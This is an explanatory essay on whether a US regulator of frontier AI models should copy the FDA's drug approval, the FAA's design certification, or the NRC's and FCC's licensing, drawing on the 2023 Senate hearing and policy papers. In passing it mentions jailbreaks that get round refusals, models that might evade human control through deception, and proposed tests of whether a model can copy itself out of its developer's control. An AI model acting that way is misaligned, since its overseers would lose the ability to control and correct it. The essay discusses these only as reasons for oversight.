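# The FDA, FAA, NRC and FCC as Models for an AI Regulator

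## Four agencies proposed as models for an AI regulator

Since 2023, senators, researchers and company executives in the United States have proposed a public body that would examine the most capable AI models and decide whether their developers may release them. They usually explain its role by comparing it to a federal agency that already grants or refuses permission in another industry, most often the FDA, FAA, NRC or FCC.

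- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug. The company must first show that the drug is safe and that it works for a stated use.
- The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design of an aircraft before airlines may carry passengers in it. It also certifies the airlines and pilots who operate the aircraft.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses companies to build and run civilian nuclear reactors. Each licence covers a particular plant, and the NRC can suspend or revoke it.
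- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses the use of radio frequencies, so that a broadcaster or a mobile operator may transmit on a stated band. It is also the general regulator of the communications industry.

A licence is official permission to carry on an activity under certain conditions, and the agency can withdraw it. Certification is an official finding that a design, product or person meets set standards. Approval regulation is a wider arrangement in which a firm must run tests and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. The best-known example is drug approval.

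### Frontier models and the reasons for judging them early

A general-purpose model is an AI model that people can use for many tasks its developer did not choose in advance. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on general-purpose models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Nobody can measure a model's capability before it exists, so proposals often use a compute threshold instead, which is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which the rules apply. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggested an initial threshold of about 10^26 FLOP, perhaps more than any model had taken to train by then.

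"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" defines a frontier model as one that could have capabilities that threaten public safety on a large scale, such as enabling a non-expert to make a new biological weapon or evading human control through deception. The definition uses "could" because many of the precautions the paper proposes have to start before anyone knows what the model can do. It excludes narrow models, such as a program that searches for toxic molecules, because their developers can foresee the harm and more targeted law can deal with it. The paper concedes that the definition is too loose to put into a statute.

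The case for public oversight rests on three problems. First, capabilities can appear unexpectedly. Overall performance improves smoothly as training grows, but particular skills, such as answering questions in Farsi, have appeared quite suddenly, though some researchers dispute this reading. Users also find more capabilities after release. Telling a language model to reason step by step, for example, made it better at solving problems. Second, safeguards can fail. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get round the refusal. Third, models spread. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the trained parameters of its language model LLaMA, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. The most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create at the time, but running one costs far less, so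 many more people can misuse a frontier model than could build one. Rules for specific sectors, such as hospitals or power stations, would miss much of this misuse, because criminals and hostile governments do not work in a regulated sector.

If a model's abilities surprise its developer, testing before release looks essential, but the same surprises limit what the tests can find. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that a developer must put a model in front of a million people to discover some of what it can do. They propose that developers run capability evaluations before release to test what a model can do, especially whether it can do dangerous things. Developers would then repeat the risk assessment whenever significant new information came in.

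### Permission before release and penalties afterwards

Some rules let a firm go ahead at its own risk. If it breaks a standard or hurts someone, an agency fines it or a court orders it to pay, much as a driver is fined for speeding. Other rules require the firm to get permission first, much as a new driver has to pass a driving test.

Anderljung and colleagues describe both after-the-fact enforcement and licensing for AI. Under after-the-fact enforcement, the government makes safety standards mandatory and gives a supervisory authority the power to publicly name offenders, fine them and, in bad cases, shut them out of the market. Financial regulators already work this way. Such an authority can act after a breach but before anyone gets hurt. Under licensing, a developer has to show that it meets the standards before it deploys a model widely, and possibly before it trains one.

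An FDA-style licensing regime would shift the burden of proof to companies, which would have to vet their systems for efficacy and potential harm before releasing them to the public. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, sees this as the regime's attraction. It also warns that such a regime could become a box-ticking exercise and invite regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees.

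Requiring permission before release adds more when the release cannot be reversed. Anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and once the developer has published them, a regulator can fine the developer but cannot recall the copies. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can withdraw or repair it, so the argument for requiring permission in advance is weaker, though someone may still steal the parameters.

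### How the comparisons entered the debate

AI Now dates proposals for an "FDA for AI" from 2017, before ChatGPT, and quotes an early one, *An FDA for Algorithms* by the lawyer Andrew Tutt. Tutt compared black-box algorithms to complex drugs, and the crises that dangerous algorithms might cause to the health crises in the FDA's history.

The subject reached a much larger audience on 16 May 2023, when a US Senate subcommittee questioned three witnesses about rules for AI. According to the printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Senator John Kennedy asked each of them for two or three concrete reforms. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a new agency that would grant and revoke licences for any effort above a certain scale of capabilities. He also proposed audits by independent experts and tests that a model must pass before deployment, such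 as whether it can copy itself out of its developer's control. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of current AI, first proposed a safety review like the FDA's, because he thought an outsider should inspect any product before a company releases it to the public at large. He also wanted an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them.

At the hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham brought up the NRC. He said that the atom bomb had put a cloud over humanity but nuclear power might help with climate change, and that nobody can build a nuclear plant without a licence. Senator Mazie Hirono asked whether the witnesses had in mind a system like the FCC's or that of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. Neither Altman nor Marcus addressed the FCC in reply. Marcus said that he gravitated towards the FDA, "at least as part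 of it", because a developer would have to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. He added that he was no expert on agencies and that the right design would probably need elements of several.

Altman's support was limited. He told Hirono that the licensing scheme was meant for models approaching artificial general intelligence, a term for systems with abilities as broad as a person's, and not for what models could do in 2023.

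Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, disagreed about the agency. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, and to rely on existing regulators. Hirono objected that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, which makes tools hard to sort by use. Montgomery agreed with Senator Chris Coons that the existing regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she conceded that some AI tools might need a licence. The law firm Pillsbury counted Graham and Senators Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the supporters of a federal AI agency at the hearing.

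*Frontier AI Regulation* followed in July 2023 and made that year's fullest argument for learning from other industries. Its 24 authors, not all of whom endorsed every claim, came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Firms in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking all have to get permission, report regularly to the government and follow safety rules. The paper cited drug sales as a precedent for licensing the deployment of a model. Licences for development are rarer in other industries, but the paper pointed to the special certificates that experimental aircraft need before a test flight, and to the federal register of people who handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins.

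They supported licensing only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They warned that imposing it on the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk. Governments would first need agreed standards, working evaluations and expert staff. They expected regulatory capture to be more likely without that staff, and even a competent regulator might entrench the largest firms.

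Two months later Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democratic chair and senior Republican of the subcommittee that had held the hearing, announced a framework for legislation. The text published by Blumenthal's office would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models used for high-risk purposes, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a developer would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would work under strict conflict-of-interest rules. People harmed by AI systems could also sue.

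Hawley and Blumenthal's framework was broader than Altman's proposal or Anderljung and colleagues', since it included a model already on the market. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, called the framework a strong and positive step, as the Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) reported with approval. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). AGORA's database entry, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, lists the framework as proposed and not enacted. Four senators later proposed a much narrower plan, described in Senator Reed's office's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. It covers only the very largest models and only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers, and it leaves open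 whether a new agency or a coordinating body would be in charge.

### Choosing an analogy

Graham, thinking of the atomic bomb, and Marcus, thinking of clinical trials, each started from one feature of AI that resembled something familiar. A different feature would have led to a different agency. In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (2024), Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, made the same complaint about earlier research. They said researchers had largely picked their case studies by intuition, and they instead searched all federal agencies for which they could find data.

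The researchers started with six qualities that seemed relevant to a regulator of advanced AI and looked for a numerical measure of each. They measured the intensity of regulation by counting binding words such as "shall" and "must" in the Code of Federal Regulations, the compiled rules of the federal agencies. They measured expertise by the share of staff with a doctorate. For enforcement against powerful companies, they took each agency's 1,000 largest fines since 2000 and kept those on companies now in the S&P 500, an index of large listed American firms. For risk assessment and the analysis of uncertainty, they counted terms from lists that outside experts had checked. They tried the same method for attention to tail risks, which are unlikely events with very bad consequences, but the experts agreed on the terms no better than chance would predict, so the researchers discarded the results.

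They rescaled the five remaining measures, averaged them for each agency and classed agencies in the top 5 per cent as high scorers. The table gives percentile ranks for eight of the 16 agencies they selected, and a dash marks missing data.

| Agency | Overall | Binding words | Doctorates | Large fines | Risk assessment | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 100 | 100 | 96 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
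| Federal Reserve | 100 | 93 | 99 | 86 | 100 | 97 |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 99 | 96 | 73 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| FAA's commercial space office | 98 | 75 | – | – | 98 | 99 |
| NRC | 98 | 97 | 88 | 48 | 98 | 98 |
| FDA | 97 | 98 | – | 90 | 95 | 0 |
| FCC | 96 | 99 | 89 | 82 | 75 | 0 |
| FAA | 96 | 98 | – | 78 | 94 | 98 |

The FDA, FAA, NRC and FCC all met the cutoff, but none scored near the top. The EPA ranked first, with an average score nearly twice that of the second-place Federal Reserve, a gap that percentiles don't show. Most of the agencies just behind the EPA supervise banks or financial markets. Anderson-Samways and colleagues also singled out the FAA's commercial space office, the Department of Energy's safety standards for nuclear facilities and some Defense Department rules as particularly relevant to AI.

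The ranking is rough. An agency that oversees many industries writes more rules, and so more binding words, than one that oversees only reactors, even if it is no stricter with any one product. The FDA tends to stop the sale of a dangerous product where another agency would levy a fine, so a count of fines understates its power. Its highest-scoring regulation covers food labels, which have little to do with why people propose the agency as a model for AI. The researchers found no individual FCC regulation that seemed relevant to AI and thought only the agency's general set-up might be worth a look. They checked their results against interviews with five specialists in regulation, who broadly supported the measures of intensity and expertise but gave weaker support to those of enforcement and uncertainty. The researchers describe the results as a list of candidates for further study and decline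 to endorse any agency's approach.

Two gaps matter more for choosing a model agency. Tail risk, which had to be dropped, is the measure closest to the reason Anderljung and colleagues gave for regulating frontier AI models. And none of the five remaining measures records whether an agency gives permission in advance or punishes afterwards. The EPA's high score is a good reason to study how it handles uncertain hazards and large companies, but it has no bearing on whether an AI developer should need a licence. For that question, the FDA, FAA, NRC and FCC are still sensible places to start.

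## The FDA model: approval before sale

People who argue for stronger AI regulation cite the FDA more often than any other agency, according to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). They are usually referring to its approval of new drugs and medical devices. Most food is sold without the FDA's prior approval, as Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter points out in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

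### How a drug reaches the market

A company first studies a promising molecule's dosing and toxicity in the laboratory and in animals. Before giving the drug to people, the company files an investigational new drug application, which the FDA reviews for up to 30 days. Trials in people then run in three phases (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024, *An FDA for AI?*). Phase I looks for basic toxicity in people who do not have the disease, and Phases II and III test whether the drug is safe and effective in patients who have it. A phase can take from a few months to four years, and companies use the results of one phase to design the next.

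The company and the FDA agree on end points, the measured outcomes that will count as success. Some end points stand in for a result that would take too long to observe. In a cancer trial, for example, researchers may measure whether tumours shrink instead of waiting to see whether patients go into remission.

The company then submits a new drug application, a huge dossier of trial results, manufacturing data and the proposed label. FDA experts have six to ten months to decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks for the stated use. They can question the data and send inspectors to check it.

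The FDA continues to oversee a drug after approving it. It often asks for more trials, known as phase IV, and inspects factories. It collects reports of harm from doctors, insurers and manufacturers, and searches health records for side effects that the trials missed. It can change the label or take the drug off the market.

### From labels to proof

The 1906 Pure Food and Drug Act mainly set rules for labels. If a drug departed from its standard form, the label had to say so. The FDA's predecessor, the Division of Chemistry in the Department of Agriculture, enforced these rules. A company could still start selling a new drug without anyone's approval.

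*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI, opens with a 1937 disaster that exposed the weakness of this system. The drug company S.E. Massengill developed a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat. Its laboratory checked the flavour, appearance and smell, and the company shipped 633 crates. Nobody tested the liquid for toxicity until doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the stock, but more than 100 people died, including children.

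Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a manufacturer had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The agency had only 60 days to refuse, and it could not demand proof that the drug worked. In 1962, Congress required clinical trials for effectiveness as well as safety and gave the agency 180 days to decide. It did so after thalidomide, which doctors gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, had caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad. The FDA had refused to approve thalidomide, and the refusal greatly strengthened its reputation. A 2007 law required the FDA to publish the analysis behind its approvals and companies to publish some of their data.

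### Testing joined to a veto

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as mandatory tests combined with a veto over all or part of what the firm wants to do next. Many rules involve tests or a veto but not both. When a government charges businesses a fee before they can open, it controls entry but learns nothing about their products. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report certain test results but gave no official the power to block a release.

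Testing and the veto reinforce each other. The FDA needs trial results to reach a decision, so it has a reason to check how companies run their trials. Companies follow its rules because it can reject their drugs. They also test more than they otherwise would, since the FDA usually wants stronger evidence than a company would want before a launch. Even a company with successful drugs has to stay on good terms with the agency, because it will need approval for its next drug and patents make the newest drugs the most profitable.

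The FDA has less power over companies once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a 2014 study by Moore and Furberg of the further research that companies had promised for drugs approved in 2008. After five years, the companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments (31 per cent) and submitted another eight studies for review, leaving 51 outstanding. Some long studies may have needed more time, and the figures cover only one year's approvals, but they fit the AI Now Institute's view that the FDA's power drops sharply after a product enters the market. The agency can still fine the company or withdraw the drug, but withdrawing a drug that patients already take is more drastic than refusing to approve one.

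This would be a serious weakness in an AI regulator, because users keep finding new capabilities after a model is released. Some of the most important evidence would therefore appear when the developer had the least reason to look for it.

### When to stop testing

If approval is hard to undo, the agency has a reason to wait for more evidence. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, modelled drug approval as a stopping problem, in which a decision-maker watches information arrive and chooses when to stop and act.

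Each drug in the model has a fixed but unknown danger, μ, which is the rate at which it would harm patients. The agency watches harm accumulate during the trials. By time t the total is

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

where z(t) is random variation and σ sets its size. The agency begins with a rough idea of how dangerous new drugs are, with an average of m and a variance of s. If it has seen a total harm of x by time t, its best estimate of the drug's danger is

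(m/s + x/σ²) ÷ (1/s + t/σ²)

This is a weighted average of the starting guess, m, and the rate of harm seen so far, x/t. As the trials continue, the weight shifts from the starting guess to the data, and the variance of the estimate, 1 ÷ (1/s + t/σ²), shrinks towards zero.

Approving the drug gives the agency a political benefit, A, which is larger if many people have the disease, few other drugs treat it and the patients are well organised. But the agency's reputation suffers if the drug hurts people. Carpenter assumes that a recall cannot repair that damage, because the public will conclude that the agency made a bad decision. If the agency knew the drug's danger, μ, exactly, it would approve any drug with μ below δA, where δ is the rate at which it discounts the future. While it is unsure, it should approve only when its estimate of μ falls to a barrier below δA. The barrier rises towards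 δA as the agency learns more.

A simpler example with invented numbers shows why the agency should be stricter. Suppose approving a drug brings 10 units of benefit. The drug has a 70 per cent chance of being fairly safe and doing 4 units of harm over its lifetime, and a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous and doing 20. The expected harm is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 20 = 8.8, so approving the drug now is worth 10 − 8.8 = 1.2. Because this is positive, an agency using an ordinary cost-benefit test would approve the drug.

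Now suppose the agency can ask for one more trial, which gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time whether the drug is safe or dangerous.

| | Chance of this result | Chance that the drug is dangerous | Expected harm | Value of approving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further trial | – | 30% | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| Trial finds the drug safe | 66% | 4.5% | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Trial finds the drug dangerous | 34% | 79% | 16.7 | −6.7 |

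After a good result the agency approves the drug and gains 5.3. After a bad one it refuses and gains nothing, but avoids an expected loss of 6.7. Waiting is worth 0.66 × 5.3, or about 3.5. Even if the delay reduces that by a tenth, waiting is worth 3.1, more than twice as much as approving at once. With these figures, the agency should skip the extra trial only if it already expects less than about 5.8 units of harm, even though the benefit is 10. But if patients are dying for lack of the drug and the delay destroys more than about two-thirds of the value of waiting, the agency should approve at once.

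In Carpenter's model, the agency never formally rejects a drug. It keeps waiting for data, and some drugs never reach the threshold for approval. The real FDA behaved much the same way when he was writing, since a company could submit more evidence after the FDA judged its drug not approvable.

The regulator's starting guess matters a lot. The FDA received more than 10,000 new drug applications between 1950 and the time of Carpenter's paper, so it had a good idea of how drugs tend to go wrong. A new AI regulator would have only a handful of earlier AI systems to go on, so its guess would be less certain. In Carpenter's model, that extra uncertainty lowers the barrier and makes waiting more attractive.

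Approval before sale also gives large companies an advantage. A large firm can survive a delay that would ruin a start-up, and it may also get faster decisions. In Carpenter's model, the agency treats all firms alike but still decides faster on those that have submitted many products, because it is less uncertain about them. This can hold even if a firm's safety record is somewhat worse than average. Carpenter cites a 1995 report by the General Accounting Office and a 1997 study by Olson, which both found that the FDA was quicker with companies that had submitted more applications. An AI agency could favour the biggest developers in the same way, even without improper influence from them.

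### The case for copying the FDA

In the passage of *An FDA for Algorithms* that the AI Now Institute quotes, Tutt also argues that the FDA met strong resistance at every stage but became a lasting part of American government because it could respond to health crises and prevent them. He wanted lawmakers to learn from that history so they would not have to repeat it. *Certified Safe* compares the United States in 2024 with the country just before the 1937 poisonings, when drug companies decided for themselves what to test. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* adds that AI companies have already broken voluntary commitments, and quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute as saying "we cannot rely on the goodwill of AI companies".

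The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, applies the FDA's approach to foundation (general-purpose) models. Stein and Dunlop admire how much of a product's life the FDA covers, from before the design stage to monitoring after sale. They also cite the agency's power to inspect a company's data, processes and systems at will.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal borrows from the rules for high-risk medical devices, as Digital Watch reported in *Ada Lovelace institute publishes new report on applying FDA oversight Lessons*. For the riskiest class of device, a company must submit laboratory results on matters such as toxicity, wear and shelf life. It must also submit its clinical study plans, data on every patient, and records of complications, device failures and complaints. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could not submit only a summary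 of its best results.

The AI Now Institute makes a different argument, that an agency's veto makes companies produce knowledge. The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who advised the project, has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Companies did the research because they could not sell their drugs without it. AI developers also know less about their products than they could, and have commercial reasons to keep what they do know secret. If they needed approval, they would have to investigate their systems and document the results.

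The institute contrasts this with red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The company usually chooses the methods and measures, and the exercise doesn't show whether the product works as advertised. FDA reviewers judge safety and effectiveness together. The institute wants the same for AI, because nobody can judge whether a risk is worth taking unless there is evidence of the benefit.

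Carpenter and Ezell give the FDA only part of the credit for this knowledge. Its standards developed alongside advances in pharmacology, and cancer researchers, especially at the National Cancer Institute, contributed a lot to the practice of testing drugs in phases. The FDA's veto got companies to use good methods, but the agency did not have to invent those methods alone. An AI regulator would likewise depend on outside research into AI testing, which is much newer than the science of drug trials.

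The AI Now Institute does not endorse a new agency. It thinks FDA-style review works best for a finished application with a particular use, such as a tool that screens job applicants, because reviewers can test whether it does that job safely. The uses of a general-purpose model are too varied to list in advance. For these models, the institute would require at least documentation, and it suggests drawing on financial regulation to handle systemic risks. This is a large reservation because Altman, like Anderljung and colleagues, wanted licences for the general-purpose models themselves.

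### What an AI developer would file

The most detailed plan for an AI dossier comes from *Certified Safe*. It takes most of its structure from the certification of aircraft designs and adds elements of drug review. A new Federal AI Administration would have to approve both the training and the release of any model above the threshold that Anderljung and colleagues had suggested, 10^26 FLOP. Before training, the developer would submit an application with five parts:

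- a full description of the model, including its architecture, its training data and how the developer plans to release it
- a timeline for training, with the amount of computation for each stage
- forecasts of what the model will be able to do at various checkpoints, which are saved versions of a partly trained model
- safety measures, including regular evaluations, that could cope with somewhat greater capabilities than the forecasts predict
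- security arrangements for the data centres, the code and the staff accounts that give access to the model

The agency would examine the forecasts most closely, because they determine how strict the precautions must be. A developer that forecasts too high pays for safeguards it does not need. If it forecasts too low, the agency may pause training, for example if the model already matches the best existing systems a third of the way through training and is still improving fast.

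While training continues, the developer and the agency would write two more documents. The certification basis would list everything the model must satisfy for a particular kind of release, and the certification plan would describe the tests used to show that it meets those requirements. One requirement might be a low rate of harmful answers on a standard test of social bias. If the model turned out to be able to browse the web by itself, the agency might add a requirement that it respect websites' instructions to automated visitors. After training, the developer would run the tests and the agency would check the results. If the results were good enough, the agency would issue a deployment card setting out the conditions of release.

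Agreeing on the tests beforehand, like agreeing on end points before a drug trial, prevents the developer from choosing a flattering measure after seeing the results. But the requirements in *Certified Safe* cover safety and security, and do not oblige the developer to show that the model is useful. A drug company must show that its drug is useful, and the AI Now Institute considers this requirement essential.

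*Certified Safe* admits that nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements or design a reliable test for each one. A long list of precise tests could create an illusion of safety. The paper proposes starting with broad principles and making the rules more specific as the agency gains experience. It also warns that a company might falsify its results or use an uncertified model internally. A veto that applies only to sale is weaker for AI than for drugs, because an AI company can use an unreleased model in its own business, while a drug company cannot earn much from a drug it may not sell.

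### Six conditions for approval regulation

Carpenter and Ezell looked for the features of the drug industry that make approval regulation workable there. They identified six conditions.

1. The regulator can identify the thing it regulates. For drugs this is the molecule, and the law defines what counts as a new one.
2. The regulator can identify the firms involved. Drug development is expensive and companies have to claim patents, so it is usually clear who is developing what.
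3. Tests can identify and measure the risks. Many drugs can damage the liver, for example, and researchers have established ways to estimate how likely and how severe the damage is.
4. The regulator can see that testing takes place. A company has to register an experimental drug with the FDA before trials, and hospitals, funding bodies and outside statisticians are involved in the trials too.
5. The regulator can see that a product is under development or on sale. Patients usually want their insurance to pay for treatment, which makes a secret market in new medicines hard to run.
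6. The structure of the industry and the institutions around it support the other five conditions. There are few enough drug companies for the FDA to watch them, and doctors enforce professional standards of their own.

Some of these conditions exist partly because of regulation. Drug companies register experimental drugs because the law requires it, and they have compliance departments because they have to deal with the FDA. So an industry that does not meet the conditions now might meet them later under lighter rules, such as a duty to register models or report incidents. Carpenter and Ezell think that frontier AI fits several of the conditions poorly at present, but they treat this as an empirical question and do not claim that approval regulation for AI is impossible. The drug industry does not fit the conditions perfectly either. People take unapproved supplements for their health, and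 companies leave many important trials unreported.

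## The FAA model: certification of a design

*Certified Safe* took its certification basis and certification plan from the FAA, which uses both to approve aircraft designs. The FDA judges a new drug mainly by its results in patients, but the FAA cannot wait for crashes to show how safe an airliner is, so it relies more on engineers' analysis of what might go wrong. In June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the United States should model AI regulation on the FAA.

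### Permissions for the design, the factory and each aircraft

The U.S. Code lets the FAA issue many kinds of certificate. An airline passenger depends on at least five of them.

- A type certificate approves a design. Under the U.S. Code, the FAA issues one when it finds that the aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the agency's standards.
- A production certificate allows a manufacturer to make copies of the approved design. The FAA first audits the factory's quality system, as the FAA's *Production Certificates* explains.
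- An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is in a condition to fly safely. A manufacturer with a production certificate can get one for each new aircraft without submitting further evidence.
- Pilots need certificates of their own.
- So do airlines.

The type certificate takes the most work. According to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), the company first presents its design and applies. The FAA then draws up the certification basis from its existing rules. If the aircraft has a feature that those rules do not cover, the FAA can add special conditions or accept another solution that is equally safe. In its certification plans, the company names a test, analysis or inspection for each rule. The FAA checks that the prototypes match the drawings and oversees the flight tests. Company employees make many of the detailed findings on the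 agency's behalf, a practice that drew heavy criticism after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

The power to write special conditions is attractive for AI because a regulator could deal with a new kind of model without waiting for legislation, but it does not make approval quick. In February 2026, senators from both parties introduced a bill to streamline type certification for novel aircraft such as electric air taxis, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). One sponsor, Peter Welch, had supported a federal AI agency at the 2023 hearing.

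The FAA keeps its authority after an aircraft enters service. It issues airworthiness directives to correct unsafe conditions, according to the National Academies. A directive may require owners to inspect or replace a part. In a serious case, it can ground every aircraft of that type until the owners fix the fault. The FAA can also suspend or revoke certificates.

The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, investigates accidents. It can recommend changes but cannot order the FAA to make them. Because it did not certify the aircraft, it can criticise the certification without having to defend its own decision.

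### One failure in a billion hours

The FAA limits how often a system may fail based on how bad the result would be. The table gives the limits for large airliners from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance to manufacturers.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | about 1 in 1,000 |
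| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators reckoned that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. They also assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures, and they divided the risk equally:

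10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The limit of one in a billion applies to each kind of catastrophic failure, not to the aircraft as a whole. The FAA also says its figures are not targets for the accident rate.

No manufacturer could confirm by flying that a catastrophic failure would occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Even if 1,000 aircraft flew day and night without the failure, it would take about 340 years to show this with 95 per cent confidence. Engineers calculate the probability instead. In fault tree analysis, a common method, they start from the catastrophic failure and work back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. They then calculate its probability from the failure rates of individual parts, which are high enough to measure.

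Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aircraft has two hydraulic pumps and can fly safely on either one. Each pump fails once in 100,000 flight hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the limit. But if a fire that destroys both pumps breaks out once in 10 million flight hours, the chance rises to about 10⁻⁷, which is 100 times the limit, and more reliable pumps would hardly reduce it.

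Manufacturers have to look for events that could disable several systems at once, such as a bird strike, lightning or a maintenance error. They also have to consider failures that nobody notices. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the backup has already failed, the main system must fail no more than once in a million hours to keep the chance of losing both at one in a billion per hour (10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹).

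The FAA never relies on the calculation alone. It does not allow a design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however rare the manufacturer believes that failure to be, except for a few failures that are close to physically impossible. If experience shows that a failure can happen, a calculated probability below one in a billion is not sufficient evidence that the design is safe. The FAA does not ask for the probability that a pilot or mechanic will make a mistake, because it thinks nobody can calculate one reliably. Instead, specialists judge whether the crew would notice the problem and have time to respond, and they may test this in a simulator.

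### Why software gets no failure rate

Pumps wear out, and engineers can count how often this happens. A mistake in a computer program, however, is present in every copy from the start, so a backup computer running the same program may fail at the same moment as the first. It therefore gives less protection than a backup pump does. Testing cannot find every mistake, because a complex system can be in more states than anyone could list or try.

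The FAA therefore judges software by how carefully the developer wrote and checked it. The usual standard is DO-178C, published by the industry body RTCA. It has five levels, based on how severe the harm from a malfunction could be. Level A covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, and Level E covers software with no effect on safety. The more severe the possible harm, the more checking the developer has to do and the more evidence of it they have to keep.

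Much of the work is tracing requirements. Engineers start with what the aircraft must do, derive what each system must do, and continue until the requirements are detailed enough to turn into code. At each step they show that the new requirements cover the old ones. They then test the code against the requirements. A reviewer can trace any piece of code back to the requirements that explain why it is there.

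This is evidence of careful work, but it does not give a probability of failure. People who cite aviation's one-in-a-billion standard as a target for AI sometimes overlook this. An AI regulator that followed the FAA would have to require the developer to explain how a model's parts produce its behaviour, but it would not have to require a failure rate for the model.

### The FAA's own plan for AI

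That part of the method does not work for machine learning. According to slides by the FAA (2024), an FAA advisory committee recommended in 2022 that the agency start work on AI, and the agency released its plan, the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, in August 2024. The roadmap covers only AI in aircraft, but it is the best evidence of how well the FAA's methods apply to a system that nobody designed line by line.

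A neural network gets its abilities from training, which adjusts a large set of numbers called weights. Engineers can state what the finished network should do, but they cannot trace an individual weight back to a requirement. The FAA gives the example of a network with thousands of weights, each used in simple arithmetic. It concludes that its existing guidance on software and complex hardware is inadequate for such systems. Failure analysis is also harder because engineers may be unable to identify the ways a network could misbehave. The agency expects its general regulations to remain adequate, which require a system to do its job and keep the effects of failure acceptable without specifying how an engineer must prove it.

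The FAA treats AI that stays fixed after training differently from AI that keeps learning in flight. The agency can examine each version of a fixed system before anyone installs it, but a system that keeps learning may have no stable version to examine. The FAA regarded systems that keep learning as a research topic and expected them to remain one for more than three years. For fixed systems in the most critical roles, it thought internationally agreed methods might be possible in three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029.

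Until then, the FAA wants to gain experience where mistakes matter less, such as in small drones, experimental aircraft and functions whose failure would have minor effects. It is also studying a safeguard where a monitor watches the AI's output and switches to a simpler system if the output goes outside set limits. The roadmap asks why the simpler system should be only the backup if engineers can guarantee that it is safe.

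The FAA is working with NASA on a more general approach. A developer would have to argue that it has correctly defined the system's purpose, that the system fulfils that purpose, and that anything else the system does is harmless. The FAA expects the last point to be the hardest. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a later study for the US Department of Transportation, also called for new standards and certification processes. Its research ended in September 2024, so it may not reflect what the FAA has done since.

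These difficulties arose with networks that do one job in surroundings that engineers can largely describe. A frontier model has far more weights and no single job. The FAA's cautious way of gaining experience is also hard to copy. An aircraft manufacturer can confine a neural network to a minor function for years before giving it a more important one. Users of a general-purpose model choose its functions themselves, and some will choose dangerous ones as soon as it is released. A developer could imitate the FAA's approach only by limiting who may use the model or what they may do with it.

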